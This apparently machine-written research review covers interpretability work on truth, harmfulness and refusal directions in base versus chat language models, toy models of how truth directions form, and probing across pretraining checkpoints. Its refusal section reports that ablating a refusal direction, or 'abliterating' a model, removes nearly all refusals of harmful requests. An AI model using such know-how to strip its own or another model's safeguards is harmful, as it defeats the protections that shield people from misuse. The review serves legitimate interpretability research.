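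Before post-training begins, the truth direction in these models can already be decoded and used to change their outputs, and post-training leaves it in place. This is the firmest result in these comparisons. But the statements are short and unambiguous, so we don't know whether it holds for disputed or complicated claims. Du and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the prompts they used to find the direction included the worked examples. If they did, the direction could partly represent the answer the model was about to give. The steering results also don't show whether the models rely on the direction when they write ordinary text.

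An experiment on factual knowledge suggests that post-training preserves the base model's representations of facts but also adds new ones that the base model can't use. Du and colleagues took pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They ran the model on the false statement and replaced the activation at one token and layer with the corresponding one from the true statement. If the answer moved towards "TRUE", that location carried relevant knowledge. The locations were almost the same in the base and Instruct models, with correlations of at least 0.98 in Llama. Activations from the base model nearly always worked when inserted into the post-trained models, but activations from the post-trained models often failed in the base model.

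### The refusal direction mostly doesn't transfer forward

The same researchers got a very different result for refusal. They used Arditi and colleagues' procedure to find a direction in each model, then tested it on 100 new prompts of each kind. In Llama, the base directions had very low cosine similarity with those in the SFT and Instruct models.

The next table gives the refusal rates when Du and colleagues ablated or added each direction. "Own" means the direction from the chat or SFT model itself, and "base" means the direction from the base model (forward transfer).

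| Model | Harmful: no change | Harmful: ablate own | Harmful: ablate base | Harmless: no change | Harmless: add own | Harmless: add base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 85% |

Forward transfer clearly failed in Llama Instruct and Gemma. Ablating the chat model's own direction almost eliminated refusal, but ablating the base model's direction left most of it intact. Adding the base model's direction to harmless requests had little effect.

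The results for the other two models are less clear. Du and colleagues also count Qwen as a failure, but ablating the base direction reduced its refusals from 85% to 13%, most of the effect of ablating the chat model's own direction. That looks like successful transfer, at least for ablation. We can learn little from ablation in the SFT model, because even ablating its own direction reduced refusals only to 79%. But adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

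Du and colleagues call this last result abnormal. They suggest that the SFT model is especially prone to refuse and that preference training later reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. The comparison can't test that explanation, because the Instruct model was not trained from this SFT model. Meta trained the Instruct model and an outside group trained the SFT model, both starting from the same base. The two models differ in their fine-tuning data as well as in the later stages of training.

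Two groups fine-tuned the same base model separately, but their refusal directions were at least partly interchangeable. Ablating the SFT model's refusal direction in the Instruct model reduced refusals from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests. Similar training data could explain this. Another possible explanation is that the base model already contained a mechanism for declining, which both kinds of fine-tuning built on, but which the base model's own harmful–harmless contrast largely failed to capture.

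The failures may also have technical causes. Du and colleagues added each difference in means at its original length, so a base direction could fail because it was too short. Ablation doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on a vector's direction. In Llama, the selection procedure also took the Instruct direction from the last token of the prompt but the base direction from the fourth-last. Given the short template they used for the base model, that token is probably at or near the end of the request itself. Some of the low similarity between the base and Instruct directions may therefore come from the choice of token rather than post-training. This can't be the whole explanation, because both Gemma directions came from the same layer and the final token, and transfer still failed.

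### Harmfulness is readable with or without refusal

If the base model's direction mainly represents harm, a study that looks only for harm should find that the direction survives post-training. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared 12 small models, with a base, a chat and an "abliterated" version from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). An abliterated model is a chat model with weights edited so that it can no longer write to the refusal direction. The 12 models had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, and an additional test covered larger Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion.

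Every model received the bare request without a chat template, which avoids the problem the template causes. For each coordinate, Llorente-Saguer took the highest value across the request's tokens, so he got one vector per prompt without having to choose a token position. He fitted the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then tested them on other prompts, including two collections of harmful requests that he had not used for fitting and 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

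The plain difference in means reached an average AUROC of 0.975, and a direction optimised for ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones reached 0.982. With the optimised directions, the base models averaged 0.981 and the chat models 0.984, so post-training barely improved how well a direction could detect harm. Detection was only slightly worse in abliterated models, which have had refusal removed. Llorente-Saguer puts the difference between chat and abliterated models at no more than 0.003, though the figures for individual models show a gap of up to 0.007.

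Forward transfer, in which he applied the base model's difference in means to the chat model, was also good in most families. The table shows the results.

| Family | Angle between base and chat directions | AUROC in chat model, chat direction | AUROC in chat model, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 |
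| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 |

Gemma-3 is the exception, as its harm direction turned by 73 degrees. The base direction detected harmful prompts in the chat model less well than the AUROC suggests. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 17.5% of harmful ones, while the chat model's own direction caught 75%. A linear classifier could still detect harm in the chat model, but along a different direction. Llorente-Saguer says that AUROC was at least 0.90 for every pair of versions, but the full results include two slightly lower values, both in Gemma-3. The lowest, 0.888, came from applying the chat direction to the base model.

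These AUROCs should be compared with those of a random direction, which scored between 0.54 and 0.74, partly because Llorente-Saguer chose whichever sign gave the better result for it. A more serious problem was that one dataset's harmful prompts all ended with a full stop, while the harmless ones usually didn't. Punctuation alone could separate them with an AUROC above 0.99, so he removed it. Harmful and harmless prompts still differ in vocabulary and topic, which could make any model that has learned ordinary word meanings appear to recognise harm.

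The method also doesn't identify a unique harm direction. In the chat models, the direction fitted to the highest activation values across the request was about 73 degrees from the one fitted to activations at the end of the chat template. When Llorente-Saguer removed the second direction from the activations and refitted the first, detection changed by at most 0.02. He concludes that a probe finds a direction suited to one way of reading the activations, which isn't necessarily the feature the model uses. He did no steering, so the study only supports the claim that harmfulness can be decoded from the activations.

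### How refusal can be both old and new

The apparent clash is less puzzling if recognising harm is separate from deciding to decline. The base model may already recognise harm and have some means of declining, with the two only weakly connected. Post-training would then keep the recognition and rebuild or strengthen the connection.

A made-up example shows how this could make backward transfer succeed and forward transfer fail in the same pair of models. Suppose the activation just before the reply has two coordinates, the first for harmfulness and the second for refusal. Harmless requests are at (0, 0) in both models.

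In the base model, harmful requests average (6, 1), and the model refuses when the second coordinate is at least 1, so it refuses about half of them. In the chat model, harmful requests average (1, 6) at this token, because post-training trained it to prepare its decision there, while most of the information about harm stays at earlier tokens. The chat model refuses only when the second coordinate is at least 3, because it has also learned to answer ordinary requests reliably. The difference in means is (6, 1) for the base model and (1, 6) for the chat model, and the cosine similarity between them is only 0.32.

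| Transfer | Intervention | Result | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | add (1, 6) to a harmless request in the base model | (1, 6) | yes |
| Backward | ablate (1, 6) from an average harmful request in the base model | (5.7, −0.9) | no |
| Forward | add (6, 1) to a harmless request in the chat model | (6, 1) | no |
| Forward | ablate (6, 1) from an average harmful request in the chat model | (−0.9, 5.7) | yes |

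Both teams tested Gemma 2 9B. Kissane and colleagues could induce and remove refusals in the base model using the chat model's refusal direction, while Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction had little effect in the chat model. These findings are compatible because the chat model's refusal direction exists in the base model and controls refusal there, but a researcher who contrasts harmful and harmless prompts in the base model mostly finds a different direction.

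In the example, adding (6, 1) to a harmless request brings it up to the base model's threshold but leaves it well below the chat model's. Similarly, adding the base direction in Llama-3.1-8B made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the Instruct model. Post-training must therefore have changed how the model responds to this direction, as well as which directions harmful requests activate.

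Several results support this account. In the 12 small models, recognition of harm usually carries over from the base model to the chat version and doesn't depend on refusal. The successful ablations in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma show that some models can already refuse before post-training, using the same direction as the chat model. When Zhao and colleagues did the reverse and fine-tuned chat models to comply, the harmfulness and refusal directions both survived, but harmful requests stopped activating refusal.

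Post-training probably strengthened an existing connection between the direction and refusal in some models and created a new one in others. In Qwen 1.5, ablation worked with directions transferred from the base model to the chat model and from the chat model to the base model, so post-training may have done little more than strengthen the connection. In LLaMA 1, ablation failed in the base model, and refusals in Vicuna, its chat version, depended on a direction that had no such role in the base model. Llama-3.1-8B may be closer to LLaMA 1 than to Qwen, since ablating the base model's own direction reduced its refusals only from 21% to 17%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 prompts.

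Other results have more than one possible explanation. The cosine similarities that Arditi and colleagues measured would look the same whether their direction tracked harm or refusal in the base models. Forward transfer may have failed in Gemma 2 because the link between harm and refusal changed, or because the harm direction itself moved, as it did in Gemma 3. Most of the support for separating harm from refusal also comes from combining studies of different models. The harm results come mainly from models with about a billion parameters, while the refusal results come from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of other generations and sizes.

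None of these four studies measured the link between the harmfulness and refusal directions. One way to measure it would be to find the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, then steer along the harmfulness direction and record how far the activation moves along the refusal direction. If post-training strengthens the link, the same amount of steering towards harmfulness should move the activation further towards refusal in the chat model than in its base model. This test requires finding both directions in both models and using a prompt format that the base model can follow.

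### Two endpoints give no date

Even a perfect comparison of a base model and its chat version would cover only two points in training. A direction present in the base model formed during pretraining, but it could have formed in the first billion tokens or the last. The base models' average AUROC of 0.981 for harm is compatible with either.

A base model may already have been trained on assistant-like text, as Olmo 3's was. If a refusal direction formed only when such text was introduced late in pretraining, comparing the base and chat models would not distinguish it from one that had developed throughout pretraining.

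Comparing a base model with its chat version also doesn't show when changes happened during post-training. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 21% of harmful requests to refusing 98%. That change might have happened mostly in the first few hundred steps of SFT, or gradually over all of post-training. The model might also have refused too much at first, then less as later stages corrected it. The SFT model from Du and colleagues can't serve as a point in between because it lies on a separate training branch.

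Comparing two endpoints also cannot show whether a direction formed abruptly relative to the model's capabilities. A base model differs from its random starting weights in grammar, factual knowledge and nearly everything else, so a direction that is absent at the start and present at the end could have developed alongside any of these. To find when the direction formed and how it developed, researchers need to measure it at several checkpoints from a single training run, using the same prompts, layer and token position each time.

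## A small model in which a truth direction forms

Du and colleagues found a working truth direction in base models, so predicting text must be enough to produce one. It isn't obvious why, since pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token whether or not the text is accurate. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that a model would learn to track truth because false claims tend to appear together. On a page claiming that the moon landing was faked, for example, the best prediction is often another false claim. They tested the idea in a transformer small enough to analyse on paper, which let them study how a truth direction forms as well as when.

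### Do falsehoods come in clusters?

The "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model that detects one false claim can predict the rest of the text better by relying less on the facts it has memorised.

To check this, Ravfogel and colleagues used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels 112,276 events by whether the surrounding text presents them as certain to have happened, possible, or certain not to have happened. They kept only the events in the training portion that were labelled as certain either way, which left 71,274 events in 2,913 articles. Of these events, 2.09% were certainly false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, so if one event in an article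 is false, the chance that another is false rises from about 2.1% to 4.3%.

The clustering is real but weak, as these figures imply a correlation of about 0.02 between the labels of two events in the same article.

A bigger problem is that the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, not whether the text is correct. Li and colleagues asked annotators to judge each event from the text alone. In "the climbers never reached the summit", reaching the summit is labelled certainly false, even though the sentence may be true. If an article confidently reported an invented battle, annotators would label the battle certainly true. So the test shows that denials cluster, as we'd expect in an article about a failed expedition, but it provides little evidence about whether falsehoods do.

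Language models also represent negation differently from falsehood. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared a general direction, which tracks truth in all sentences, with one whose relation to truth reverses when a sentence is negated. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations, and the general direction about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction was stronger.

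The hypothesis is still plausible, since a website that promotes one conspiracy theory probably promotes others. But it rests mostly on common sense, and the small model only shows what would follow if the hypothesis were true.

### Texts of four tokens

The model's training texts have the form $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo", where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes. Each subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. For example, $g(\text{France})$ is Paris.

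Each text has a hidden truth bit $T$. With probability $\rho$ (rho), $T$ is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise $T$ is 0 and both are drawn independently at random from the full list, as in "France Rome Japan Lima". Whether one pair is true therefore predicts almost perfectly whether the other is, a far stronger link than in the labelled articles.

The texts contain no clues from style or vocabulary, so the model can infer $T$ only by comparing $y$ with the attribute that usually follows $x$. "True" here means matching what usually appears in the training data, so a misconception repeated in most texts would count as true.

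Suppose a model has memorised every fact and must now predict $y'$ after "France Rome Japan". If it ignores $T$, its best strategy is to give Tokyo a probability of about $\rho$ every time and spread the rest over the other attributes. If it tracks $T$, it can be certain of Tokyo in reliable texts and treat all attributes as equally likely in unreliable ones. When the list of attributes is long, tracking $T$ reduces the average prediction loss by the binary entropy of $\rho$:

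$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This gain is 1 bit at $\rho = 0.5$, when reliable and unreliable texts are equally common, and about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$. Most of the gain at 0.99 comes from the rare unreliable texts. A model that ignores $T$ loses about 0.01 bits on each reliable text, because its prediction is slightly underconfident, but about 6.6 bits on each unreliable one. At $\rho = 1$ the gain is zero because there are no unreliable texts.

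### A true pair cancels itself out

The version that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed mathematically has one attention layer and no MLP. Its attention is fixed and uniform, so each position receives the average of contributions from itself and all earlier tokens. The model adds this average to the current token's vector, rescales the sum to length 1 (normalisation) and uses the result to predict the next token. Training changes only the value matrix $W$, which determines what each token contributes to the average.

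Each coordinate in this model has a known meaning. Every token has an input coordinate $e$, which is 1 when the model reads that token, and an output coordinate $u$, which raises the probability that the token comes next. Each position in the text also has a coordinate $p$. With 20 subjects and 20 attributes, the model has 83 coordinates.

After training with $\rho = 0.8$, the value matrix had a clear pattern. Subjects and attributes contribute

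$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

where the alphas and betas are positive numbers and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. In words:

| Token | Raises | Lowers |
|---|---|---|
| France | output coordinate of Paris | input coordinate of France |
| Paris | input coordinate of France | output coordinate of Paris |
| Rome | input coordinate of Italy | output coordinate of Rome |

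France's contribution encodes a memorised fact, since it makes Paris more likely to come next. Paris's contribution has the opposite sign on both coordinates. In "France Paris", the two contributions cancel, completely if the alphas are equal and the betas are equal. In "France Rome", the contributions of the two words fall on four different coordinates, so nothing cancels. A false pair therefore leaves a longer vector than a true pair.

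### Why normalisation turns length into a direction

Before normalisation, no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones in this model, even though their vectors differ in length. Each vector is the sum of a part that depends on the subject, a part that depends on the attribute, and a constant. The vectors for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" have the same sum as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", because both sums contain the same parts. Any linear score therefore gives the two true pairs the same total as the two false ones, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

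Normalisation changes this because it divides the vector by its length, which depends on whether the subject and attribute match. In the simplest example, all the alphas and betas equal 1. Attention averages over two tokens, so it halves the contributions from the subject and attribute. The positions also contribute, through coefficients the paper calls gammas, but these contributions cancel at the second token if the gammas are equal.

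| Pair | Vector before normalisation | Squared length | Position coordinate after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | $e_{\text{Paris}} + p_2$ | 2 | $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ |
| France Rome | $e_{\text{Rome}} + p_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-e_{\text{France}} + e_{\text{Italy}} + u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}})$ | 3 | $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$ |

The false pair has two coordinates of size 1 and four of size ½, so its squared length is $2 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 3$. The position coordinate $p_2$ is 1 for every pair before normalisation and 1 divided by the pair's length afterwards, which is 0.707 for every true pair and 0.577 for every false one. A probe that uses only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, would separate true pairs from false ones perfectly.

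The paper's printed formula gives the false pair in this example a squared length of 6 instead of 3. It omits the factor of ¼ that comes from halving the contributions and then squaring them, although the vectors in the same proof include the halving. Restoring the factor shrinks the separation but doesn't remove it, because the squared lengths still differ by $(\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \beta_1\beta_2)/2$, which is positive whenever the alphas and betas are. The probe's margin, which is half the gap between the two readings, falls from about 0.15 to 0.065.

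The model doesn't use this probe's direction, since its output depends only on the $u$ coordinates. Ablating $p_2$ after normalisation would erase the probe's signal without changing any predictions. The vector's length still affects the output, because normalisation scales the position coordinate and the next-token scores by the same factor.

### Less confidence after a false pair

The effect on predictions appears at the next token, when the model reads Japan and must predict its attribute. With the same coefficients, and leaving out the contributions from positions, Tokyo scores 0.267 after "France Paris Japan" and every other token scores zero. After "France Rome Japan", the leftover contributions make the vector longer, so Tokyo's score falls to 0.236. Paris also scores 0.236, because nothing has cancelled the boost it received from France.

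Ravfogel and colleagues prove in general that the correct attribute ranks above every alternative after a true pair, but ties with one alternative after a false pair. So the model becomes less confident in its memorised facts when the context is unreliable, as the hypothesis predicts.

Some of this would happen without normalisation, since Paris would still compete with Tokyo. The solution is also far from ideal, because the best prediction after a false pair gives all attributes equal probability.

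### How gradient steps build the pattern

In snapshots of the value matrix at steps 20, 100 and 500, the memorised facts appear first. Subjects then begin to lower their own input coordinates, and attributes their own output coordinates. The link from an attribute back to its subject forms last.

In a version without positions, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three very large gradient steps are enough to produce the pattern. Two of the steps train the model to predict $y$ from $x$, and one trains it to predict $y'$. Each has a fairly intuitive effect:

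1. Starting from a matrix of zeros, the model links each subject to its attribute.
2. Because of normalisation, the model can also raise the attribute's score by shrinking the rest of the vector, so each subject starts to lower its own input coordinate.
3. When the model predicts Tokyo, whatever remains from "France Paris" is clutter. Paris therefore learns to remove what France contributed.

Reliable texts drive all three steps, and unreliable ones have a negligible effect. The cancellation can therefore begin as a way to remove what the subject contributed in true pairs. It detects false pairs only because Rome can't remove what France contributed. The proof holds even at $\rho = 1$, and a truth direction still formed when the researchers trained the model with fixed attention on only true texts.

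The theorem supports the order in which the parts appear, but it can't explain a long delay between memorising facts and separating true from false, because everything in it happens within three steps.

### Facts first, truth much later

The delay appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of a one-layer model, including its attention and token vectors. The model had 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 256-dimensional vectors. They trained it on 50,000 batches of 128 texts, with $\rho = 0.99$. At intervals, they fitted linear probes to predict whether a text was true, using equal numbers of true and false texts. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

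The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. By then it gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 in false texts as well as true ones. Probes could not separate the two kinds of text until about batch 7,500, when they abruptly began to do so. By that point the model had seen nearly a million texts, of which only about 10,000 were unreliable.

At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute in false texts. So truth became readable at about the time it began to affect predictions. But Xun found that in Pythia a probe could read the target variable long before the model's output reflected it. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that this lag isn't inevitable.

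The trained model produced the cancellation slightly differently from the hand-analysed one. Its token vectors were no longer fixed, and along their main axis of variation each subject's vector became roughly the negative of its attribute's vector, so the average of a matching pair was close to zero. As in the simpler model, probes did no better than chance before normalisation but worked after it.

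Truth was much easier to read at $x'$, where the model is about to use it, than at $y$. In one set of runs that varied the numbers of facts and coordinates, Ravfogel and colleagues report final AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.62 at $y$. The AUROCs at $x'$ were 0.75 to 0.96, except in models with only 32 coordinates, which stayed at chance. In four of five runs with three layers, the model computed truth at $y$ and then copied it to $x'$. Someone looking for a truth direction at only one token could therefore miss it, or find it in only some runs.

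### When false texts become rare

The truth direction appeared later when the training texts were more reliable. This roughly fits the entropy formula, since the gain from tracking truth is smaller when the texts are more reliable. At $\rho = 0.999$ the gain is only about 0.01 bits, yet the direction still formed. The researchers have no theory that predicts the exact timing.

At $\rho = 1$, no truth direction formed in the fully trained model, although one formed in the version with fixed attention. Every text is true at this setting, so Japan alone is enough to predict Tokyo, and the earlier pair only interferes with the prediction. A model whose attention is trained learns to ignore that pair. Ravfogel and colleagues show mathematically that the gradient on true texts pushes attention towards $x'$, which would stop the model from comparing $x$ with $y$.

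They acknowledge that this argument doesn't explain why attention stays on the first pair when $\rho$ is just below 1. It probably stays there because some texts are unreliable and the first pair helps identify them, but their analysis doesn't establish this.

These results complicate the original explanation, because with fixed attention a truth direction can form even when tracking truth has no benefit. With trainable attention, it formed only when at least a few texts were false. Real transformers have trainable attention, so the second case is more relevant to them. Still, the first case shows that finding a truth direction in a model doesn't prove that having one lowered the model's pretraining loss.

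### The same order with real sentences

The next experiment used ordinary sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as where someone works or what language they speak. Ravfogel and colleagues made false versions by replacing the attribute with another of the same type. They joined sentences into pairs that were both true or both false, again with $\rho = 0.99$, and trained small transformers that had MLPs and two attention heads per layer.

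The models again memorised facts quickly. Later, they separated true from false and became less certain in false texts. By the end of training, probes on the final layer were nearly perfect for the relation shown in detail, which is where people work. Memorisation took about the same time in every run, but in some runs the model was quicker to lose confidence in its memorised answers when the text was false.

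In the one-layer model, probe accuracy rose early, dipped and then rose again. If a direction can fade and return like this, a researcher with only a few checkpoints could easily misjudge when it formed.

The sequence therefore isn't limited to four-token texts or models without MLPs. Ordinary web text might not produce it, though, because the researchers built the co-occurrence of true and false statements into the training data. They also trained each model on one relation at a time, so a truth direction for workplaces might not work for languages.

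### False context in Llama-3-8B

To test the hypothesis on a real language model, Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B fill in the last word of sentences about which language a person speaks. Before each sentence, they placed others of the same kind that were either all true or all false.

The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. That fits the hypothesis, but the false sentences also show people paired with the wrong language, and the model could imitate that pattern without representing truth in general.

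Linear probes separated true from false sentences with more than 95% accuracy throughout the middle and later layers. The researchers computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 and added three times that vector to the activations. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

So the direction has a causal effect in this setting, but the steering result doesn't show that false sentences normally lower the model's confidence through it. One way to test that would be to ablate the direction and see whether false context still lowers confidence as much. The paper reports no such test, and no comparison with random directions of the same size.

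### One relation or many

Ravfogel and colleagues describe their model as a proof of concept and think it unlikely that real language models use the same mechanism. False claims in real text aren't random substitutions, since some errors are much more common than others. Real facts also constrain one another. For example, a town in France can't also be in Japan. They also examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation there.

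They also acknowledge that their synthetic texts contain only one kind of relation. A truth direction in the usual sense has to work for capitals, languages and chemistry, and it could take longer to form than a direction that works for just one of them. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies a similar question with shapes and colours. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the direction that separates squares from circles among red objects and the direction that separates them among blue objects. A value of 1 means that both colours share a single shape direction.

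In a deep image network, this similarity rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. For a simpler linear network, Yang and colleagues could solve the training dynamics exactly. The final similarity is

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ measures how strongly the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to how strongly they depend on shape alone, and $\nu_y$ measures the same for the outputs the network has to produce. The similarity ends at 1 if either is zero, and at 0.6 if both are 0.25. When the similarity is lower, a shape probe trained only on red objects makes more mistakes on blue ones.

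If truth behaves like shape in this example, a model could have a readable truth direction for each kind of fact well before it has one that works for all of them, and perhaps never have a perfectly shared one. The analogy is limited because truth in the four-token texts depends on whether a subject and attribute match, which a purely linear network can't turn into a direction. That is why normalisation was necessary.

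Truth directions in larger models also seem to vary in how general they are. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found some directions that work across many domains and others that work in only a few, and its results suggest that the most general ones may not be what makes a model's output truthful. It also found that post-training moved the representation of sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) away from those of other kinds of lying, so the stability that Du and colleagues found may not extend to every kind of falsehood. The point in training at which a truth direction forms may also depend on which statements researchers use to find it.

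## Truth across pretraining checkpoints

To determine when a truth direction forms, researchers need to know how well a probe would score on an untrained model. Even a network with random weights preserves information about the words in its input, which a probe might use.

### Untrained weights

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this baseline in Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the model's weights with random ones and recorded layer-12 activations for true and false statements about which class an animal belongs to. They trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements and tested them on the rest.

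| Probe | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Difference in means | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |

The probes could therefore read truth perfectly after the model was trained but not before, at least for this topic and layer. They could not construct a truth direction from the words alone. The 0.58 also shows how far a score can be from 0.5 when there is no truth signal.

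### Facts and truth in Pythia-6.9B

The most detailed published series between those two endpoints comes from a preliminary analysis by Ravfogel and colleagues. In their toy model, a truth direction appeared abruptly, long after the model had memorised the facts. They looked for the same sequence in Pythia-6.9B, using inputs of four factual statements, with the first three either all true or all false.

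They took three measurements on the last statement. Memorisation is how often the model's top prediction was the correct word. The entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model's prediction of that word was after a false context than after a true one. The probe predicted from the activations whether the context was true or false. The table shows 11 of their 15 checkpoints, with approximate token counts.

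| Step | Tokens (billions) | Memorisation | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.435 | 0.217 | 0.648 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 42 | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 126 | 0.772 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 210 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.818 |
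| 120,000 | 252 | 0.842 | 0.536 | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 273 | 0.858 | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Memorisation reached half its final value near step 5,000. The truth probe took about twice as long, until near step 10,000, to get halfway from 0.5 to its final score of 0.831. In the toy model, the probe took more than seven times as long as memorisation and stayed at chance for nearly all of the delay.

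The probe's lag behind memorisation in Pythia is also less consistent than the halfway points suggest, and is clear only around step 10,000. At step 3,000, memorisation had reached 28% of its final value and the probe had made 26% of its rise. The figures were 75% and 77% at step 20,000, and 88% and 91% at step 60,000. Ravfogel and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, so the data support a truth direction that forms gradually alongside factual knowledge better than one that forms in a separate, later phase.

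Pythia models learned truth fairly late compared with other things. At step 1,000, when Xun's probes for simpler variables already worked almost perfectly, the truth probe was still at chance. Its performance started to improve at about the time the preference for correct word forms levelled off in Shirin Abkenar and colleagues' data. Most of the improvement came while the model's vectors for words were still developing.

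### What the Pythia probe measured

The probe classified the context, so its score doesn't directly measure whether the model recognised the last statement as true or false. This matters for the comparison with memorisation, because a model can tell the contexts apart without knowing every fact. Recognising one false statement is enough to identify an entirely false context.

If the model knew each fact with a probability of 0.435 at step 5,000, independently of the others, it would know at least one of the three statements before the last one in about 82% of inputs ($1 - 0.565^3$). A probe that made full use of that knowledge would have an AUROC close to 1, but the actual AUROC was 0.648. The model had therefore apparently learned the facts well before it represented their truth in a form the probe could detect. This is better evidence for a lag than the halfway points, but it depends on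 memorisation being a fair measure of knowledge. Some correct completions were probably lucky guesses, such as "French" for someone with a French name.

The model's predictions responded to false context at least as early as the probe did. By step 3,000, the entropy gap had reached 42% of its final value, when the probe scored only 0.587. In Xun's tasks, by contrast, the output lagged well behind the probe. However, the entropy gap doesn't require a truth direction, because a model could also become less certain if it detects an unusual pairing of words or starts to copy the pattern of mismatched pairs.

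The probe's scores appear quite noisy. The first three checkpoints all scored below 0.5, including 0.435 at step 512. A model with no knowledge of truth should score about 0.5, so the lower scores must come from the data or the way the researchers trained the probes. This can happen if the true version of a context is in the training set and the false version is in the test set, because a probe that has learned only the topic would then mislabel the false version. Whatever the cause, the 0.587 at step 3,000 is hard to interpret, because the score at step 0 was even further from 0.5.

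The probe's score also dipped from 0.835 to 0.783 at step 130,000, then recovered to 0.831. The entropy gap reached its highest value at that checkpoint, but it should have shrunk if the model had temporarily become worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones. The dip therefore looks more like a problem with the probe than a change in how the model responds to falsehood.

### Why the rise was gradual

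Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that Pythia's rise was gradual because a real model is trained on new facts throughout pretraining. Their mathematical analysis of the toy model assumed that it processed every fact in a single gradient step, so it could finish memorising before it began to separate true from false. Pythia was still learning some facts while it already represented the truth of others, which would explain why the probe and the entropy gap rose before memorisation levelled off. They also attribute the modest final scores to undertraining, since other researchers have reported that Pythia models were trained on too little text for their size.

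This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, truth should become readable first for common facts and later for rare ones, and the curve for any narrow group of facts should be steeper than the average curve for all facts. The published table combines all the facts, so it can't show either pattern.

Real models don't seem to use the toy model's mechanism either. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the signal in Pythia-6.9B built up over many layers, with no sign that normalisation created it. The toy model's abrupt transition may therefore be weak evidence about timing in real models.

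### Early separability in Amber and OLMo

An earlier study had found that truth could be read from a model's activations soon after pretraining began. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed all 360 public checkpoints of Amber for five properties related to trust: truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness. For each property, they trained 11,520 linear probes, one for each of the model's 32 layers at every checkpoint, using the activation at the last token.

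For all five properties, accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated without a clear trend. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, around layers 12 to 18. Qian and colleagues saw the same pattern in the first 60 checkpoints of OLMo, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as Olmo 3.

This looks earlier and flatter than the Pythia curve, but the truthfulness data may explain much of the difference. Qian and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often invite a popular misconception. One example is what would happen if a penny dropped from the Empire State Building hit you. They paired each question with a correct or incorrect answer and trained the probe to tell the correct pairs from the incorrect ones.

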